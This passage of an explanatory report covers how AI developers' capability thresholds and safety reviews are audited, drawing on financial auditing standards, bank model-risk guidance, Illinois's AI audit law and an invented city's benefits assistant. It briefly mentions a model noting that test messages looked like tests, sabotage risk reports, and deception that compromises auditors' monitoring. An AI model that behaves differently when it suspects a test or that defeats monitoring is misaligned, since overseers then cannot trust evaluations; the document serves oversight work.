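Anthropic had the same difficulty with its threshold for AI research. In February 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, even if the model hadn't crossed the threshold. This avoids disputes about whether a model has crossed it, and also makes the threshold less important.

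### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Developers worry about AI that does AI research because it could leave them less time to notice and fix other problems. Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress speeds up dramatically, probably because of automation.

For the second route, Anthropic must "observe or expect" that AI's overall abilities are improving at double both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest such rate it has seen over at least three generations of models. Automation must be a plausible cause of much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

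Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. If better algorithms and more computing normally multiply the effective scale of training by nine in a year, the doubled rate would multiply it by 81. Doubling researchers' productivity isn't enough, because they may then have to wait for computers.

Version 3.4 added another condition in July 2026. If AI tools doubled the pace of research but a chip shortage halved it again, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because progress would be continuing at its old speed and might keep doing so. This fits Anthropic's aim of detecting the start of a runaway process. However, the condition does little to show how much of the research AI is doing, and research could speed up abruptly if the shortage suddenly ended.

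The policy doesn't name a test for AI's overall abilities, so Anthropic has to choose one. AI may improve faster on tasks with a clear right answer than on other tasks, so a measure based on tasks with clear answers could show a doubling that hasn't yet happened in overall ability.

The baseline is also open to dispute. If AI was already speeding up progress during the years chosen for comparison, a true doubling would look smaller than it is.

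The words "or expect" allow Anthropic to conclude that it has crossed the threshold before it observes a doubling. This leaves more time to prepare than waiting for a doubling to appear in finished models, so the wording is cautious in the same way as OpenAI's rule for Astra.

An expectation is also harder to check than an observation. Outsiders can't see most of the evidence behind it, and a company under more commercial pressure could follow the same wording but delay a finding by lowering its expectations. An outside review of a heavily redacted risk report is required only after Anthropic concludes that a model crosses the threshold, although the trust can ask for one earlier.

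Anthropic can continue its work after crossing the threshold, but crossing it calls for ambitious security research, complete records of important AI development, systematic checks of how its models behave, and risk reports on all of this. Anthropic's promise to delay development or release covers only certain cases. One is when it clearly leads every competitor and can't yet make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. Another is when all its closest competitors can make that argument and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. In other cases, it may still pause and says it would strongly consider doing so.

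### What two reviewers could disagree about

Two independent reviewers could agree on every score and still disagree about whether Astra had crossed the threshold, even if both had OpenAI's framework, everything OpenAI knew about Astra on 7 August, and the later test results. One might say that a browser and an operating system aren't "many" critical systems, while the other might also count the phones and cloud databases in Irregular's tests. They might also disagree about "hardened", since OpenAI's experts reported attacks on hardened products and Irregular saw none on fully hardened ones.

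The "cannot rule out" rule would settle much of the reviewers' disagreement, because both would probably admit some doubt. They would then disagree about whether the safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk when the model resists 91.5% of attacks and sits behind further layers that four companies failed to break. A reviewer who worries about ordinary criminals might think they do, while one who worries about a government's hackers, with months to spend, might want evidence about that kind of attacker. The release decision could depend on which attacker the reviewers choose to consider, and running the same tests again would not resolve that choice.

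Under Anthropic's policy, the reviewers would first have to choose a measure of overall ability and a baseline. They would then need to forecast future models, and the policy doesn't specify how far ahead to look or how confident they must be. A reviewer who thinks the doubling is 60% likely within a year could report that Anthropic should "expect" it, while another could wait until it seemed 90% likely. Even if they agreed on the forecast, they could differ about how much of the speed-up came from automation rather than additional staff and computing.

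xAI's limits remove most of these disputes, but two reviewers could still argue about which requests belong in the restricted set and what counts as an answer. They could also agree completely that a model had passed and that the limit was far too loose.

A developer could measure how much its policy leaves to interpretation by giving several reviewers the same file, as in the noise audits of Kahneman and colleagues. It could then settle the points they disagreed on before testing the next model. For the cyber threshold, it might list ten products that count as hardened, state how many of them a model must break into without help, and specify the kind of attacker the safeguards have to stop.

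## Auditing the review

A developer can follow its own policy and still release a dangerous model if the policy is too weak. An auditor could confirm that xAI had kept to its loose 2025 limits, and readers might conclude that the model was safe.

An auditor should therefore check separately whether the team followed its written procedure and whether that procedure was good enough. The auditor can do most of the first check from files and logs. For the second, the auditor has to judge the criteria, the test questions and the grading against something outside the procedure. In the invented city, an auditor might find that the team tested the benefits assistant exactly as the protocol required, but that the caseworkers' guess used to set the emergency limit was far too optimistic.

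The city asks the county's audit office to audit the review, because the council's own auditor advises on waivers and would be checking some of their own work.

Financial auditors have tools for this kind of work. In the US, auditors of listed companies follow standards set by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron.

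### A file that an outsider can follow

PCAOB's *AS 1215*, in a version that takes effect on 15 December 2026, requires that an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the work be able to understand from the audit file what the team did, when, and with what results, and to tell who did the work and who reviewed it. A team reviewing an AI system can apply the same test to its own file.

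In the invented city's second emergency test, the team left out 200 transcripts in which the model remarked that the message looked like a test. An outsider needs to be able to find those transcripts, the rule for excluding them, who applied it and when. If the file contains only the final count of 3,130, the outsider has to trust the team about the rest. Under the standard, a spoken explanation can clarify written evidence but isn't persuasive by itself.

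The file must also include significant evidence against the conclusion and any disagreements about it. Complaints from the tenants' charity about joint tenancies, for example, stay in the file even if the director approves the release. Auditors have 14 days after their report to assemble the file. After that, they may add to it, with a date, a name and a reason, but may not delete anything.

They keep the file for seven years. A language model may be gone long before then, so the city can't count on generating the replies again and has to store them in full.

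### Which mistakes matter

Any audit of thousands of records will turn up mistakes, and most won't matter. PCAOB's *AS 2105* uses the US Supreme Court's definition of materiality, under which a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably have seen it as significantly changing the "total mix" of information. The city can replace the investor with a reasonable councillor who is deciding whether to release the assistant. That councillor would change their view because of a missed emergency, but not because of a wrong timestamp on a transcript.

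Suppose the review found that the assistant got three of 600 entitlement questions wrong, and the protocol allows six. If the auditor regrades all 600 answers and finds one error the review missed, the total is four and the assistant still passes. If the auditor finds that one error in a random sample of 60, the review may have missed about ten among the 600, for a total of 13. That is over the limit of six, so the missed error is material and the auditor has to look further.

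PCAOB's *AS 3105* tells auditors to weigh the nature of a misstatement as well as its amount. The emergency test allows no misses, so a single miss that the graders overlooked would change the result from pass to fail.

### Repeating part of the work

In re-performance, an auditor repeats a step from the original inputs instead of reading the record of it. Records can be badly wrong, as the surgical checklists in Copenhagen were. The city's auditor regrades a random sample of replies using the guide, without seeing the original grades. The auditor also checks each reply's model version and whether two people graded it separately.

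If an auditor checks 59 records and finds no deviations, the formula for clean trials gives 95% confidence that the deviation rate is below 5%. If one of the 59 has a deviation, the upper limit rises to about 8%. To allow one deviation and still show a rate below 5%, the auditor has to plan for 93 records from the start.

The auditor also has to decide beforehand what counts as a deviation. A grade that the guide doesn't support should count, but a reworded reply to a repeated question shouldn't, because language models vary in their wording.

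A sample of 59 can show that the team generally followed its procedure, but it is much too small to find a rare mistake. If the graders overlooked one missed emergency among the 3,130 messages, the sample would have about a 2% chance of including it. To look for missed emergencies, the auditor can use a program to search every reply for the emergency number, and have people reread any reply without a clear instruction to call that day.

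Sampling the file can't reveal a test that the team left out of it. To look for abandoned tests, the auditor needs a record that the team doesn't control, such as the supplier's bill. If the bill lists 9,000 replies and the file accounts for only 7,500, someone has to explain the other 1,500.

### Opinions, and refusing to give one

Financial auditors can give four kinds of opinion on a company's accounts, rather than just a pass or fail. PCAOB's *AS 3101* describes when they may give a clean, or "unqualified", opinion, and *AS 3105* describes the three alternatives. The city could use the same four kinds, and would need one opinion on whether the team followed the procedure and another on whether the procedure was adequate. The examples here are opinions on whether the team followed the procedure.

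| Opinion | On a company's accounts | On the invented city's review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unqualified | They are fair in all material respects | The team followed the protocol in all material respects |
| Qualified | They are fair except for a stated matter | The team followed the protocol, except that only one person graded the replies in Somali |
| Adverse | They are not fair | The team loosened the grading guide after seeing the results |
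| Disclaimer | The auditor gives no opinion | The supplier withheld the logs, so the auditor can't tell |

The PCAOB requires a qualified opinion to include the word "except" or "exception", because phrases such as "subject to" aren't clear or forceful enough.

The disclaimer is the auditor's equivalent of an inconclusive result. When a client significantly restricts an audit, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion, so the client can't get a clean one by hiding the evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the most advanced AI developers, goes further and says the auditor should draw adverse inferences if a developer refuses access without a good reason.

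The invented city holds the release if the auditor gives an adverse opinion or a disclaimer on either question. If the auditor gives a qualified opinion, the director must answer each exception in writing before deciding whether to release the system.

### How banks check their models

Banks rely on statistical models for tasks such as scoring credit applicants, and bank supervisors expect independent experts to check the models. The best-known guidance on these checks was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued in 2011. On 17 April 2026, they and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026).

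The central practice in the guidance is "effective challenge", in which experts examine a model critically, from its development through its use, and get it changed where necessary. They need the right expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to bring about the change. Standing is easy to overlook, but expertise and independence would achieve little if the city's director could ignore the auditor without giving reasons.

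Validators examine whether a model's design makes sense, compare its outputs with what later happened, and watch for changes while it is in use. They generally do the first validation before a bank starts using the model. If the business need is urgent, the bank may use it earlier, but it should then explain the model's limitations to the people concerned and consider controls such as restricting its use.

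Internal auditors judge whether the validation was rigorous and don't usually repeat it. The invented city has the same layers, with a supplier that tests its own product, a review team that tests it again and an auditor who examines the review.

Banks have the same difficulty as the city with products they buy. A vendor may not share the code or data behind its model, but under the guidance the bank should still understand the model and check its results.

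The 2026 guidance is more relaxed in tone and scope. The regulators expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. If a bank considers a model immaterial, it may only need to list the model and watch for changes that would make it material. Supervisors won't criticize a bank just for ignoring the guidance, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists other documents the regulators withdrew at the same time, including a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and the OCC's handbook on model risk.

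The new guidance excludes AI agents and generative AI (including language models) because the regulators consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". It still covers other kinds of AI model. Banks have to use their general risk management to determine suitable controls for the excluded systems. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the regulators would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents.

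A city or company can still use the principle of effective challenge in its own reviews. But SR 11-7 has been withdrawn and its replacement doesn't cover language models, so neither is a current standard for validating one.

### What AI developers have to show outsiders

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, an outside party checks every year whether the company followed the policy's procedures. But outside experts normally have to review the substance of a report only if it is heavily redacted and covers a model that crosses the automated-research threshold. Anthropic could therefore receive a good procedural review in a year when no outsider had to judge whether its safeguards were strong enough.

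From 2028, Illinois will be the first US state to require audits of AI developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires this of companies with over $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has followed the act's rules on safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they manage catastrophic risks. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

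The auditor's report must describe any material deviations, assess the company's internal controls in detail and list any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign the report. Brundage and colleagues say this requirement has improved results in financial auditing.

The Illinois audit mainly checks whether the developer followed the rules. A developer has to describe how it sets its capability thresholds, but the act doesn't specify how strict they should be, so a company with loose thresholds could comply. An auditor who thinks they are too loose has some room to say so when assessing the internal controls, but the act doesn't require an opinion on whether they are adequate.

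Auditors will get access to everything they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. However, the developer may make them read it on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. That could leave the auditors without a file from which an experienced outsider could reconstruct their work. To address this, the developer could keep a sealed copy of everything the auditors read, while the auditors keep a hash of it.

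The public and the state will see less than the auditor. The developer publishes a redacted report within 30 days and sends the same version to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), an analysis by the law firm DLA Piper, points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full report. The developer chooses the redactions and must explain them as far as secrecy allows.

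Readers would be better protected if the auditor also stated whether the redactions hide anything material. There is a precedent, since METR has read the unredacted version of a developer's safety document and could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable.

### How much assurance an audit gives

The finding "We found no evidence of danger" means little after a few weeks of questioning a model, but much more after years of access to a company's records. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels so that readers can tell such findings apart. The costs they give for these levels are their own rough estimates.

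| Level | Duration | What the auditor can see and do | What the audit can miss | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Query several versions of a model, interview key staff and read selected documents | Gaps between documents and actual practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Months | See part of a model's inner workings, interview staff widely and repeat a sample of the company's tests | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
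| 3 | Several years | Examine any model, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Use tamper-evident records and surprise inspections, with several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible.

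Most outside evaluations at that time did not meet even the first level. Brundage and colleagues report that most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and that developers could influence the timing, scope and publication of the work through private contracts. An evaluator who wanted access to the next model had a reason to avoid an embarrassing finding about the current one. Developers also changed their systems without giving outsiders time to update their assessments.

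Access has since improved. Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but that questions remain about the science and the evaluators' independence. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make the results useful now that major developers have promised access to their operations. It would help to report what the evaluators couldn't see. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its assurance level and anything the audit excluded and why, including any denial of access.

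### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Illinois developers will choose and pay their own auditors. The auditors' fees can't depend on the result, but auditors will still have an interest in being hired again the next year. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and the German payments company Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients.

Letting companies certify themselves has a worse record. Before two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, the US aviation regulator had let Boeing certify 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator reported undue pressure from management, and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. Congress limited self-certification in 2020.

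Independence rules from finance would help, such as a waiting period before an auditor may take a job with a client. Another common rule is that an auditor's independence is in doubt if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its income, but this would be hard to apply because there are so few frontier developers. Insurers could pay for the audits instead of developers, since insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk, or a regulator could pay from a fund that all developers contribute to. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence on how well such arrangements work, and don't yet recommend one.

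Taking the choice of auditor away from the developer may matter more than changing who pays. If a regulator assigned the auditors and fixed their fees, a developer could pay them but couldn't reward leniency. In the invented city, a simpler solution is for the council to hire the county's auditors without giving the supplier or the benefits director a say.

### Paperwork that displaces attention to hazards

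Staff who expect an audit may put their effort into the review file instead of the AI system. Financial auditing has this problem too. Brundage and colleagues write that its focus on procedure can miss systemic problems, and that there is a persistent gap between what the public thinks an audit guarantees and what auditors promise.

An audit can also give a misleading picture of the company even when its findings are correct for what it examined. Auditors might find a developer's public product well controlled while its staff use an internal version with broader permissions and weaker safeguards. Or the developer might relax a filter a week after auditors tested the model with it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company and to let a finding lapse when the conditions behind it change.

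Security testing offers a partial remedy, because testers are hired to break into a system by any route within agreed limits, and the client can't pass on good paperwork alone. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to have similar freedom to choose their methods and to widen their scope when something looks wrong.

The invented city's auditor keeps one day in five free to search for problems. On one such day, the auditor calls the emergency number given in the assistant's replies late on a Friday afternoon to see whether anyone answers. This part of the audit is less repeatable, because a second auditor might spend the day differently and find something else. The auditor should label such findings as the result of a search and leave them out of the sample's deviation rate.

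### No agreed standard

Illinois requires auditors of AI developers to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Malackowski and Malackowski object that the law describes a profession that doesn't exist (*Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, 2026). Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist evaluation organisations had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety at the end of 2025. They agree that there are no detailed enough and widely accepted criteria for auditing frontier AI systems.

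The objection is weaker when an auditor is checking whether a team followed its procedure, because the written protocol is the standard. The invented city's auditor can check whether two people graded each reply without a national rulebook. But such an audit can establish less when the protocol is vague, as with OpenAI's requirement to "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

The objection is much stronger for adequacy. A clean financial opinion means that the accounts conform to an established reporting framework, and AI safety has no equivalent framework. An auditor can still compare a procedure with the law, industry practice and the harms it is supposed to prevent, but should publish the criteria and explain why they were chosen. If two competent auditors then disagree about whether a 0.1% limit on missed emergencies is strict enough, the council can see which assumption they disagree about.

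The history of product safety suggests that demand for testing can create a profession of testers. Independent laboratories such as UL, whose mark appears on 22 billion products a year, developed their standards over decades, and governments often had to make testing compulsory before every manufacturer took part. AI auditors have less time, since Illinois has given them until 2028, and the systems they examine change faster than household appliances. The first audits will probably have to help create the standards that the law requires auditors to follow.
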